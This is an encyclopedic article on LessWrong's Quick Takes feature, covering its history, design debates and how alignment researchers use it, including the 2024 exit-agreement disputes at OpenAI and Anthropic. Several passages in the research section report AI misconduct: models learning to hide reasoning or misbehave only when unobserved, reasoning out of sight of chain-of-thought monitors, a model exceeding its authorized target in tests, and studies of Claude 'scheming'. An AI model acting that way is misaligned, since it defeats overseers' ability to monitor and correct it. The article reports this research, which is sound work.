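# LessWrong Quick Takes (formerly Shortform)

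## What Quick Takes are and how they work

Quick Takes is the short-post feature of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making that hosts much of the public discussion of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want). A quick take has no title and is short or quickly written. The site stores it as a comment on its author's page and shows it on the homepage alongside longer posts. The feature was called Shortform from July 2019 until 2023, and many users still call a quick take "a shortform".

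Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after three years of writing on a group blog called Overcoming Bias. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. In the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), Ruby, a staff member, gives this as the historical reason a site about human rationality has so many posts on AI. LessWrong is now run by Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that depends heavily on donations. Lightcone also runs a conference campus in Berkeley and the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment researchers. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. Judging by the dates in LessWrong's *Site Meta* index, the team didn't take the Lightcone name until October 2021, so the people who built Shortform were called "the LessWrong team".

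Every post and comment on the site has a karma score, which readers raise or lower by voting. An upvote is supposed to mean "I want to see more of this". Users also have karma, which is the total from their posts and comments, and the more they have, the more their votes count. Readers can also hold down the button to cast a strong vote, which counts more than a normal one. Because some votes count more than others, a score of 50 can come from far fewer than 50 people.

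In June 2022, the LessWrong team added a separate pair of buttons for agreement votes to all new comment threads. Readers use them to record whether a comment seems right, regardless of its other merits. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, adopted the feature from LessWrong. On that forum, agreement votes don't affect anyone's karma or the order of comments. A quick take is technically a comment, so it gets both scores. It can have high karma and negative agreement if readers are glad somebody wrote it but think it is wrong. In practice, people don't always keep the two judgments separate. The developers intend the karma vote as an overall verdict, but one of them has admitted that people still strong-upvote whatever their own side would cheer for.

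LessWrong uses "frontpage" to mean both its homepage and the status that lets an item appear there by default. Moderators review each new post to decide whether it gets that status. A frontpage post must be relevant to the site's main interests, stay useful after the week's news has passed, and try to explain rather than persuade. Other posts remain "personal". They stay on the author's profile and in the archive, and readers can tick a box to see them on the homepage too. Moderators don't review quick takes one by one, and quick takes count as frontpage unless a moderator moves them to personal.

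### Homemade feeds and the 2019 launch

For more than a year before the feature launched, some users improvised it by publishing an ordinary post, called something like "So-and-so's Shortform Feed", and writing their stray thoughts as comments underneath. Few people saw these comments because each one usually dropped out of Recent Discussion, a homepage list of the latest comments, within a couple of hours.

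When the team decided to build shortform as a proper feature, it nearly gave it another name. *“Shortform” vs “Scratchpad” or other names* (2019), a thread from a day or two before the launch, says that the shortforms people were writing often weren't short. The team's favourite alternative was "Scratchpad", although that made the writing sound more disposable than it was. A user called Pattern replied that "short" described the time spent, which sometimes produced a long text and sometimes a brief one, and suggested many other names, from "Quick Thoughts" to "Bricks and Phantasms". This reading removed the main worry of the developer running the thread, that he couldn't describe "shortform" without confusing people. He still leaned slightly towards Scratchpad, but the team kept the old name.

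Raemon, a LessWrong developer, announced the official Shortform beta on 27 July 2019 in *Shortform Beta Launch*. He borrowed from Pattern in describing shortform as writing that is "short in length, or written in a short amount of time", and gave three reasons for wanting it.

The first came from Facebook. Raemon would write three to five paragraphs there, see that they looked about the right length, and post them. On LessWrong, the blank white page and handsome serif type made him feel he should write three pages, so he did, and the idea came out worse.

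He also wanted somewhere to think aloud. An idea can be hard to explain, and early on the author may not know whether it is any good. People who have been following the author's thinking can often help anyway, even if the explanation would mean little to a stranger.

Sometimes a writer doesn't yet know whether a text will be a passing note or a treatise, and Raemon did not want to spend effort deciding in advance. He wanted an editor that felt "unopinionated" and a submit button he could press without wondering whether he had written "good enough content". He added that some shortforms would end up as major posts after revision.

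Only the first of these reasons concerns length, which partly explains why so many shortforms ran long. Raemon later described a broader aim. He had wanted people to feel comfortable writing up half-formed ideas anywhere on the site, but many had told the team that they didn't, so Shortform was a way to tell them that they should feel comfortable doing so at least there.

### From the text box to the reader

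*LW Team Updates* (Ruby, 2019) listed three places where a user could start a shortform in August 2019: the menu under their username, a button on the homepage above Recent Discussion, and a text box on a new page at /shortform. When a user submitted their first shortform, the site automatically created a container post in their name and saved the text as a top-level comment on it. Their later shortforms went under the same post.

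In the database, the post and its comments each get a true-or-false "shortform" flag, which lets the site's searches find them. According to Raemon, the flag was most of the technical change. Otherwise the official feature worked just as the homemade feeds had, and the team converted every old feed it could find. In an early bug, a visitor opened the /shortform page and found the text box already filled with a private message from about a year before, probably because the shortform and private message boxes had at some point shared a storage slot in the browser.

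New shortforms also appeared in two places besides Recent Discussion. The /shortform page listed everyone's shortforms, putting those with the newest replies first and showing the three latest replies under each. The daily view of the All Posts page, LessWrong's archive, showed each day's top five shortforms, with the rest behind a "load more" link. In the naming thread, somebody had asked what would still formally distinguish a shortform from a post if both were on the All Posts page. The answer was that shortforms had no titles and used a sans-serif font; the remaining difference was how formal they felt.

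The three-reply limit caused trouble straight away. Suppose B objects to A's shortform, C answers B, and two more replies follow. The page shows C's comment and the two later ones but hides B's, so C's answer to B appears directly under A's text and reads as an answer to A. A user who ran into a case like this called it "really super duper misleading". Raemon pointed out that a small "show parent" icon marked such replies, and said that the way Facebook cuts threads short had annoyed him too until he learned to click. The user replied that Facebook never hides a comment while showing a direct answer to it, and that the icon was so faint that it was hard to find even for someone looking for it. The user added that empty boxes in place of the missing comments would at least have kept the indentation right. Raemon agreed that showing the nesting might be the correct fix, but said it would take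 longer to build than the alternatives.

Another reader criticized the whole design. LessWrong already had open threads, which are recurring posts where anyone can raise any topic, and this reader saw no functional difference between those and the feature the team had just launched. The reader also asked why the planned extras, such as subscribing to a person's shortforms or turning one into a post, shouldn't be added to all comments, where they might be just as useful.

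Raemon conceded that open threads and shortform were "basically the same mechanics with different vibes", and said he had mostly wanted features that would be useful across the site. But he defended the way shortform felt. A container post has one person's name on it, unlike an open thread, and Raemon thought this gave authors a greater sense of owning both the page and each item on it. He also thought the /shortform page felt more like Facebook or Tumblr than like an open thread. He had little evidence for these psychological claims beyond his own sense of the site and the fact that users had gone to the trouble of making such pages for themselves. The latter is decent evidence, since open threads had been available to those users all along. When the EA Forum adopted Shortform, its team told users that the feature was in effect one gigantic open thread.

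### The new name and the move to the homepage

The EA Forum shared LessWrong's code but had its own developers, who changed the name. On 29 June 2023, Hasselblad (2023) announced in *agnestenlund's Quick takes* that Shortform on the EA Forum was now called "Quick takes". It also had its own section on the forum's homepage, with a text box so that users could write a quick take without first finding the right page. Users who preferred less attention could untick a "Frontpage" tag. Hasselblad explained that the old version was tucked away and hard to read, and that most users didn't understand its name.

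Raemon took much the same view of LessWrong's version that summer. He wrote that Shortform was "a bit too buried" and that he wasn't getting discussion from the people he most wanted to hear from. The EA Forum's homepage section seemed to have helped a lot, and he thought LessWrong might copy it or do something similar.

LessWrong did the same before the end of the year and also adopted the name. A member of its team has since given the EA Forum's developers most of the credit, and said the new display was meant to be subdued enough that writing a quick take didn't feel high-stakes, while still letting the best quick takes become as visible as the best posts. Before the 2019 launch, one user had advised keeping shortform off the homepage, arguing that a really compelling feature would succeed without it. Four years of Shortform had more or less tested that idea, and neither team liked the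 result.

LessWrong and the EA Forum ran on the same code "until recently", according to *EA Forum update migrating to a new codebase* (2026). LessWrong rebuilt its version in 2025, and the EA Forum's developers are now rewriting theirs from scratch, so the two versions of Quick Takes may well become more different.

### Quick Takes today

LessWrong still uses container posts. According to the standard notice at the top of user Ariel G.'s, it is a "special post for quick takes" where only the owner can create top-level comments, and whatever appears there also appears on the Quick Takes page and the All Posts page. Anyone else can reply to those comments. The old name, Shortform, remains in the web addresses of container posts and in many of their titles.

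Because quick takes are comments, they have no titles or topic tags, readers cannot filter them by subject, and they are harder to find by searching than posts. At the launch, Raemon promised a feature for turning quick takes into posts, which was meant to solve this for the ones that deserved it. A month later, Ruby described a "create draft post" option that would copy any comment into a draft for its author to edit and publish. For a shortform, the replies could also move to the new post. According to a follow-up soon afterwards, the work was "hitting some difficulties". Years later, after the name change, users in a discussion of moderation were still asking for a way to convert quick takes, and one remarked that without it an author who picks the wrong format can only feel bad about the choice. The team has never announced that the feature is finished, so an author who wants a post will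 probably have to copy the text by hand.

The homepage has changed more. By the spring of 2025 it had a list of posts and sections for quick takes, popular comments and featured material, while events, bookmarks and half-read posts had separate pages. Ruby suspected that users were missing a lot they would have liked. On 28 May 2025, Ruby (2025), in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* introduced a single scrolling column that mixes new and archived posts, quick takes and comments, based on a guess at what each reader wants. It replaced Recent Discussion, at first for volunteers and a test group and later for everyone. Readers can follow particular users to see their writing more often, and can also use a purely chronological feed of the people they follow.

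Short items were one reason for building the feed. Ruby thinks some conversations don't belong in the comment section of any post. Someone writes a paragraph or two and other people discuss it, as on Twitter, and quick takes had already moved LessWrong partway towards this. A feed would help readers keep up with these conversations. To keep them readable, it shows one line of a thread at a time, a comment followed by a reply and then a reply to that reply. Readers can click to see the other branches, or may be shown them later. Each reply therefore sits below the comment it answers, as the unhappy user of 2019 had asked, but most of the tree is hidden.

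Several readers disliked the idea. One wrote that LessWrong was good because its conversation centred on posts a few thousand words long, and feared that a column where short items could be read in place, beside links to long ones, would favour the short ones. Another said they already spent more time on the site than seemed wise, "especially since the introduction of quick takes". Others were content, including one who had used the feed for weeks and found its contents better on average than those of Recent Discussion, which had sorted only by date.

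Ruby shared the first reader's fear and had described it at some length in the announcement, using the example of films giving way to television episodes and then to fifteen-second clips. Ruby proposed judging the feed by better measures than time spent scrolling. One possible measure was all the reading that began in the feed, including posts opened from it. That doesn't quite meet the objection, since an hour of quick takes would count as much as an hour with a long essay. The other was how quickly the feed led a person to something substantive. That comes closer, but someone would have to decide what counts as substantive.

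Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, assessed the feed in December 2025 in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, the organisation's yearly fundraising appeal. He reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, and even he had found that Recent Discussion no longer showed him what he wanted. He was "not totally satisfied" with its replacement either. He called the algorithm "kind of janky" and said it showed him too many old posts and too little current discussion. The team also hadn't worked out how to display a deeply nested comment thread in a feed, particularly to someone who had already read parts of it. He still thought the feed was a lot better than Recent Discussion, and he meant to keep working on it.

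## What alignment researchers post as quick takes

Raemon wanted Shortform partly as a place to think aloud, and alignment researchers use it that way. They also post research notes, criticism of AI companies and requests for help. Most of the cases below come from a few prolific authors, so they don't show how common each use is.

### Thinking aloud about strategy

Around autumn 2024, judging by events mentioned in the replies, Ruby of the LessWrong team posted "very rough" thoughts on whether technical alignment work can still finish in time. Ruby guessed that at the current pace researchers could probably solve the technical problem within 50 years, but that humanity would probably build lethally powerful AI in 5 to 15. Technical work would therefore matter only if it made the whole field about ten times faster, because doubling the speed would still be too slow.

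Meeting the shortest deadline would take a tenfold speed-up, while fitting 50 years of work into 15 would take a little over threefold. Ruby allowed for a smaller speed-up if AI development slowed down, and later in the same take used a fivefold speed-up as the cut-off for what seemed worth doing.

The other way to close the gap is to delay AI. Ruby thought only a delay of decades would be enough, although a short one could buy time to arrange a longer one. Ruby expected businesses and governments to resist because AI is valuable. If regulators limited computing power, companies would work on better algorithms, and if countries signed a treaty, some would cheat in secret. Two determined sides would probably settle on a compromise law, which might not be enough. Ruby became less interested in ordinary technical research and more interested in persuading people to slow down and in AI tools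 that would specifically speed up alignment research.

One reader asked how anyone could build such tools without also speeding up AI development, since companies could adapt almost any technique for their own ends. This is a serious problem for the plan, because if alignment research and AI development both go five times faster, alignment is as far behind as before, relative to the time left.

Others disputed the 50-year estimate. One thought the remaining work was mostly building large datasets about human values, which might take 5 to 10 years. Another doubted that even 50 years would be enough unless people found a way to make themselves more intelligent. The argument depends on this number, and nobody in the thread had much evidence for theirs. If the 5-to-10-year estimate is right, alignment is nearly on schedule, and the doubling that Ruby dismissed could decide the outcome.

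In another quick take, Ruby compared AI agents to chimpanzees that move 100 times as fast as humans and outnumber them 100 to one. Speed and numbers might make up for lower intelligence, so people could lose control of AI agents before the agents became smarter than humans. One reader objected that Ruby had underrated the chimpanzees, because at that speed they would be missiles that could sink battleships.

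### Research ideas in progress

Some quick takes are research proposals. In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used her feed to sketch PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a protocol under which an AI would work out who its user is and what that person wants. PreDCA builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn when the truth about its environment may not be among the hypotheses it can consider. Kosoy explained the theory that April in an interview on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP.

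The AI starts with many hypotheses about the universe, each describing the whole world, including the AI, from outside. For each hypothesis, it works out which programs are running. To test for a program, it checks whether the world would look different if the program's output were different. If so, something in the world must be running that program.

Next, the AI looks for agents among the programs. An agent should be much better than chance at achieving its goal. Let P be the probability that a randomly chosen policy would achieve the goal at least as well as the agent's policy, and let K be the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal. The agent's score is −log P − K. If one random policy in a million does as well, the first term is about 20 bits. Subtracting K keeps an ordinary table from counting as an excellent agent whose goal is to be exactly that table, because a complete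 description of the table is long enough for K to cancel the first term.

A precursor is an agent, such as the user, that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. But under some hypotheses the world is a simulation, and the precursors include whoever runs it, who might want to manipulate the AI. The AI discards those hypotheses. It then pursues the goals the user had before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

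Kosoy listed the weaknesses of her own proposal. The definition of a precursor might have serious flaws, and she had no concrete plan for classifying precursors, which would require knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI was confident it had identified its user, it would defer to that person only to the extent that the goals it had inferred required.

Kosoy soon took the idea beyond her feed in a recorded talk, which another researcher wrote up as a post full of formulas. According to *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, the proposal differs from most others because it relies entirely on one mathematical formalization. Kosoy accepts the risk because she thinks only a watertight theory will work. When a critic suggested that simulators might still pass as the user, she described a stricter test that rejects any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

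Other research notes are much smaller. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, wrote two paragraphs after talking to Logan Riggs, who had worked on the "tuned lens", a tool that translates a language model's internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next word. Its results suggest that a model's layers represent information in somewhat different coordinates. If so, researchers can't directly compare a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another, as two existing methods do. Saunders proposed using the tuned lens's translations to correct those methods. He added that somebody would first have to adapt the lens to recover the input word as well, and linked to the code.

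Saunders's container post, which includes this note, appears on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a LessWrong account alone isn't enough to post. His page on the Forum also has his announcement that he had left OpenAI, so the Forum's selection isn't purely technical.

### Companies and new results

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, often comments on AI companies. On 23 May 2025 he criticised Anthropic for weakening a security standard shortly before applying it. He had first posted the criticism as a thread on X, then reposted it on LessWrong and the EA Forum (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025).

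The standard, ASL-3, is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. It is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", and called this a minor revision. Greenblatt pointed out that the term now included any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic hadn't said how many people that was, and he guessed it could be a large share of the technical staff. Since criminals often break in by hacking an employee's account, he also doubted that the company could keep them out without meeting the old standard.

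Anthropic's justification was that theft contributes little to the main danger at this level, which is amateurs using a model to make weapons. Greenblatt answered that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and then spread it. He added that ASL-3 security would have to protect every later model until one reached the ASL-4 threshold, by which time AI might be making AI research five times faster. He also wondered why Anthropic had changed the rule if its security already met the original one. He thought the company might have been breaking its own policy, although it could have been relying on temporary measures too burdensome to keep.

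One reader thought this confirmed that such policies are public relations and that companies will rewrite them whenever they get in the way. On his LessWrong feed, *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, but said Anthropic's employees didn't regard it as PR. He also guessed that LessWrong users were too pessimistic about the company's leaders and its employees too optimistic. In the best reply, a commenter objected to measuring trust on a single scale. The commenter thought Anthropic's leaders were better than most people at discussing how alignment might fail, but still expected the pressures of a trillion-dollar industry to overwhelm their integrity.

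Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy. Williams and Freund call the new version its most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Another criticism of the company's security also first appeared as a quick take. The full post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* credits Zach Stein-Perlman with raising the matter in his shortform more than two months earlier.

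Greenblatt has written several times about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. In autumn 2025 he complained that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't disclose whether they trained against it. Penalizing bad reasoning in training may teach a model to hide it. OpenAI claimed not to train this way. Greenblatt wanted companies to "feel some heat" for not disclosing this, and Anthropic soon clarified its practice in the documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5. He thanked the company, though the timing alone doesn't prove that his complaint prompted the clarification.

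In another thread, readers argued about why OpenAI's models reason in such strange English. Some thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, produces this by default, and cited a paper that had found illegible reasoning in several models. A sceptic replied that badly configured servers could explain the results for one of those models, R1. Several replies deep, somebody reported that the worst gibberish was largely missing from newly released samples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3, taken before its safety training. The safety training therefore seemed to be responsible.

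By 2026 Greenblatt had a more basic worry, that models might not need to write out their reasoning at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", while earlier models had managed only basic word problems. If the next few generations made similar jumps, he wrote, reading a model's chain of thought would no longer be a useful way to oversee it. He warned that Astra might have seen the test problems in training, and a reader suggested that it might be working through the problems in its written answer.

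*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports him. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that Astra can complete 50% of the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra scored too close to the maximum for a confident figure. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

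OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned. In one test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Greenblatt thought such a result could be misleading. If a company trains away the misbehaviour it can detect, the model may learn to misbehave only when it won't get caught, and its scores will improve whether or not this happens. He wanted independent researchers to check for this at every leading AI company.

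OpenAI had based that test on a 2026 incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis for an outside investigation and described the work in a quick take. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. The AI often missed key details or was overconfident, and he half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". In another take, he listed questions the team hadn't answered. The team had spent six days on site and had the full dataset only for the last two.

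He also revises his views in public. In 2026 he estimated that the initial training of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had put it about halfway between Anthropic's recent models Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos. After some quick tests, he concluded that this was much too generous and that K3 was closer to the older Opus 4.5, about eight months behind Anthropic. A reader asked how any test could separate the effects of initial and later training, which is a fair question about both estimates.

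### Announcements, requests and advice

Ruby used a quick take to find testers for a chatbot built into LessWrong. The team had connected Anthropic's Claude to the site so it would automatically find posts and comments relevant to a user's question. Each conversation cost the team money, so Ruby asked interested people to reply and, ideally, say what they would use it for. Many who replied wanted help finding earlier work on a topic, especially work that used different terms. A meetup organizer wanted reading lists. Some offered to pay, and one early user complained that the chat window opened with every new tab.

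Greenblatt also used a quick take to announce that he was working as a contractor at Anthropic. He wanted the same model access as employees for experiments showing Claude 3 Opus "scheming", or secretly working against its developers' intentions. He recommended the arrangement to other companies. One reader called it the first case they knew of in which a company had shared access to support outside safety research, then added that OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-4. Another doubted that OpenAI had given outsiders as much access as its employees had.

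In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy promised, "For the record, and for AI training data", that any future superintelligence aligned with her would fairly compensate every human or AI that had helped bring about an outcome she favoured. When somebody asked whether it would punish those who had hindered it, she replied that she had said nothing about punishment, that she reserved the right to retaliate against hostile acts, and that she didn't consider campaigning for a pause in AI development hostile.

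Researchers also give each other advice about work. Kosoy tells writers to assume their typical reader is skimming. On 7 June 2026, Daniel Tan described putting off an email about his postdoc plans because answering it seemed to require working out his whole future first. He calls this a "fake prerequisite" and says learning to notice them has helped him get unstuck. The take earned 81 karma, and Tan has republished it with others from his shortform in *Notes* (2026), on his own website.

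## Quick takes that led to wider debate

In 2024, quick takes became part of a public dispute about AI companies asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise the company. Some agreements also forbade the person to reveal that the promise existed. The dispute began with OpenAI and reached Anthropic that summer. An earlier argument, which Richard Ngo started in his shortform, was about LessWrong itself.

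### OpenAI's exit agreements

William Saunders left OpenAI on 15 February 2024 but didn't announce it until May. Posting as William_S on LessWrong and the EA Forum, he described his work at the company, where he had managed a team of four, but didn't say why he had left. When someone asked, he replied "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), a roundup of the company's departures.

A LessWrong reader then asked him to confirm or deny that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when he left, and added that silence would probably mean yes. Another commenter thought former employees had dodged this question so consistently that there must be an NDA that forbade any mention of itself, presumably with their equity at stake. Others thought there might be nothing to leak, and that people had left over ordinary office politics. Someone asked whether people bound by the same NDA could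 at least talk to each other, and was told they couldn't, because they would have to break the agreement to find out who else had signed.

This thread probably came before simeon_c's, since a reader in it was still asking whether Daniel Kokotajlo had signed. Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in April. On his LessWrong page, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he explained that he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", meaning AI as capable as people.

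In *simeon_c's Shortform*, simeon_c posted a quick take, written in ten minutes, about Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an agreement when he left OpenAI. simeon_c guessed that Kokotajlo had lost a lot of money by refusing, called this a public service, and suggested that AI safety funders give him money or recognition so that others would refuse too. Kokotajlo replied that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined, but "didn't take on any additional obligations" when he left. He said the equity he gave up was hard to value, but had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say, and he was a little afraid of media attention.

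Readers debated whether Kokotajlo should have taken the money and given it away. One thought he shouldn't have, because promising a major AI company silence should disqualify someone from leading roles in AI safety, and he might well be suited to one. Another, who had signed at least three NDAs with OpenAI (for a month's work, an event and a talk), objected that ordinary NDAs are harmless and thought the problem was non-disparagement agreements, especially secret ones. A third suggested that donors pay for a lawsuit instead of making up for the money OpenAI had kept, because a ruling that OpenAI couldn't take people's equity for refusing to sign would benefit every former employee.

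Nobody in the thread seemed sure how the equity worked. Employees at technology companies usually earn their shares over several years, and shares that have "vested" are treated as the employee's property. One reader assumed that Kokotajlo had lost only unvested shares, which people normally lose by quitting. Another guessed that OpenAI made even vested equity depend on the NDA, but was "really not confident". The first reader later added a correction saying that the guess was right and that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal".

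Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, confirmed this on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, where she wrote that she had seen the exit agreement. It banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the NDA existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

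After publication, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources told her this was a change of policy. When she asked the company, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." An EA Forum thread, *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, quotes her guess that anger among current employees had forced the change. A reader there called the change damage control because it did nothing for people who had already signed.

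Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and said the company was changing it. He said the team had been fixing the paperwork for "the past month or so", and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him. If his timing is right, the work began around the time Kokotajlo left, before the article and probably before either quick take.

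simeon_c thinks Piper probably took early hints from the thread, and that it may have prompted her investigation, and asked her to confirm or deny this. The article refers to Kokotajlo's public confirmation that he had given up a large sum to avoid signing. That matches what he wrote under simeon_c's quick take, but the article doesn't name or link to the thread. Its main evidence was the agreement itself, which nobody had posted there.

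Piper described her reporting on McKenzie's podcast, in the episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. She had heard rumours of a restrictive agreement years earlier, but she learned that OpenAI was using vested equity as the threat only when she started investigating, not long before the article. She reviewed emails between employees and the company's human resources staff, and the most useful came from people who had refused to discuss the matter by phone and asked for answers in writing. So the article seems to have used a fact that Kokotajlo had made public on LessWrong, but it rested on documents from former employees. The timing is consistent with simeon_c's guess that the thread prompted her to investigate, since readers had been arguing about the point that was new to her.

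simeon_c also credits her reporting with getting Kokotajlo's vested equity back. OpenAI later said it was releasing former employees from their non-disparagement obligations unless the promise was mutual. According to *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), Bloomberg confirmed this, but a commenter doubted that everybody had received the release email, since anyone still under the contract couldn't say so.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from around the end of May 2024, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements with OpenAI. Only five had publicly reported being released. The post's list of former employees included several people in senior AI policy or safety testing jobs, such as the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The post asked everyone who was free to criticize OpenAI to say so, which would make the others' silence more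 informative.

The count of five was a poor measure of how many people OpenAI had released. One former employee explained that his email had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he had to write back for permission before telling anyone he had been released. Piper, commenting on LessWrong, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely and said most people who got the email hadn't immediately commented publicly.

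It is also unclear how much criticism the agreements had prevented. Beth Barnes, who runs research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had signed one. She had assumed it didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, and she didn't remember the financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. In her experience, other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, and dropping the non-disparagement clause didn't change them. Researchers had promised to keep what they saw inside the companies confidential, the companies could make life harder for them or their colleagues, and they wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

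In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about the risks their employers were creating. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details about those concerns.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

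Around the start of July, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, used a quick take to accuse Anthropic of something similar. He was confident, based on private information he couldn't share, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it or tell anyone about the deal. Habryka knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad.

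An Anthropic employee first read this as a claim about all employees and objected that their own contract had no such term. Habryka then added "at least some" to his claim. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI's current employees wouldn't have seen their agreement either, because the company showed it to them only when they left. Someone who left Anthropic in June 2023 said they had never received such an offer, so the practice wasn't universal. One commenter was worried that Habryka's source might have broken a promise by talking to him, but Habryka declined to say whether they had.

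Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread. His account was new and unverified, but on 4 July another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that the comment was the company's official position. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had since decided that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

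Habryka said this looked like "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew about stated that nobody could mention the non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his own agreement had been "very explicit", although he thought McCandlish might not have known about it. Nanda also asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the agreements on matters other than safety. He later added that the company had released him from his agreement completely, but that its position on other people remained unclear.

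Habryka asked McCandlish to clarify what he meant by "unclear". McCandlish replied, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement" (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), and repeated that everyone was now free to disclose their agreements. His reply is close to an admission, but Habryka complained that it didn't answer his question. He asked McCandlish to confirm clearly that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements.

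The best defence of Anthropic came from a commenter with a startup, who had received two severance letter templates, one from a leading investor's staff and the other from a leading law firm. Both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, guessed that most startups' letters would have both clauses.

Such clauses have ordinary uses. A fired employee may not know all the reasons for the dismissal, and the company often can't explain them in public without taking legal risks or exposing other people's private business. Confidentiality keeps other employees from learning how much a departing employee got and demanding the same. The commenter added that people who wanted to criticise Anthropic could refuse to sign, and would probably lose only a few weeks' or months' extra pay. OpenAI employees who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned.

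Piper had made the same distinction when she talked to McKenzie. She disapproves of companies paying for silence, but she said the practice isn't that rare and that the OpenAI story wouldn't have drawn so much attention if it hadn't involved vested equity.

This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was as coercive as OpenAI, but a weaker one to the complaint about secrecy, which Habryka considered more insidious. If people can't reveal that they have promised not to criticise a company, others may take their silence as approval. One commenter thought it could be reasonable to pay a fired employee not to complain, but suggested a narrower contract that would let the employee disclose the deal. The startup commenter thought a departing employee could probably have negotiated this as a minor exception. But the employee would have to think to ask for it, unless the contract allowed disclosure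 by default.

McCandlish's date, 1 June, was two weeks after the Vox article and about a month before Habryka's quick take. If Anthropic began dropping the terms from its standard agreements then, the quick take didn't cause the change, and the OpenAI scandal is a likelier reason. The only evidence for the date is the company's own statement, though, and one reader asked why Anthropic hadn't announced the change when the OpenAI story broke.

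The quick take led Anthropic to disclose the practice and to tell people who had signed that they could talk about it. The thread also seems to have led to Nanda's complete release, although the company might eventually have released him anyway.

The thread also revealed how Anthropic employees can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish had mentioned an anonymous reporting line. A reader asked how it worked, and an employee tried it, stopping just before submitting a report. The line ran on an outside platform that former employees could still use. Reports went by default to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the policy, or to Daniela Amodei on the board if the person reporting didn't trust him. Readers pointed out that she is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so someone with a complaint about him might not want to send it to her. The employee agreed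 to suggest adding another board member.

### Richard Ngo's criticism of LessWrong

Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his shortform that LessWrong's epistemic standards were too low for the site to make solid intellectual progress. He meant that people believed ideas before anyone had investigated them properly. The discussion seems to date from 2020, since one participant blamed that year's pandemic for a run of weak blog posts.

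He soon conceded that it was "clearly too strong" to say that the standards ruled out any progress, and said he now thought they were low enough to be an important bottleneck. He added that he was criticising the site's mentality, not its team.

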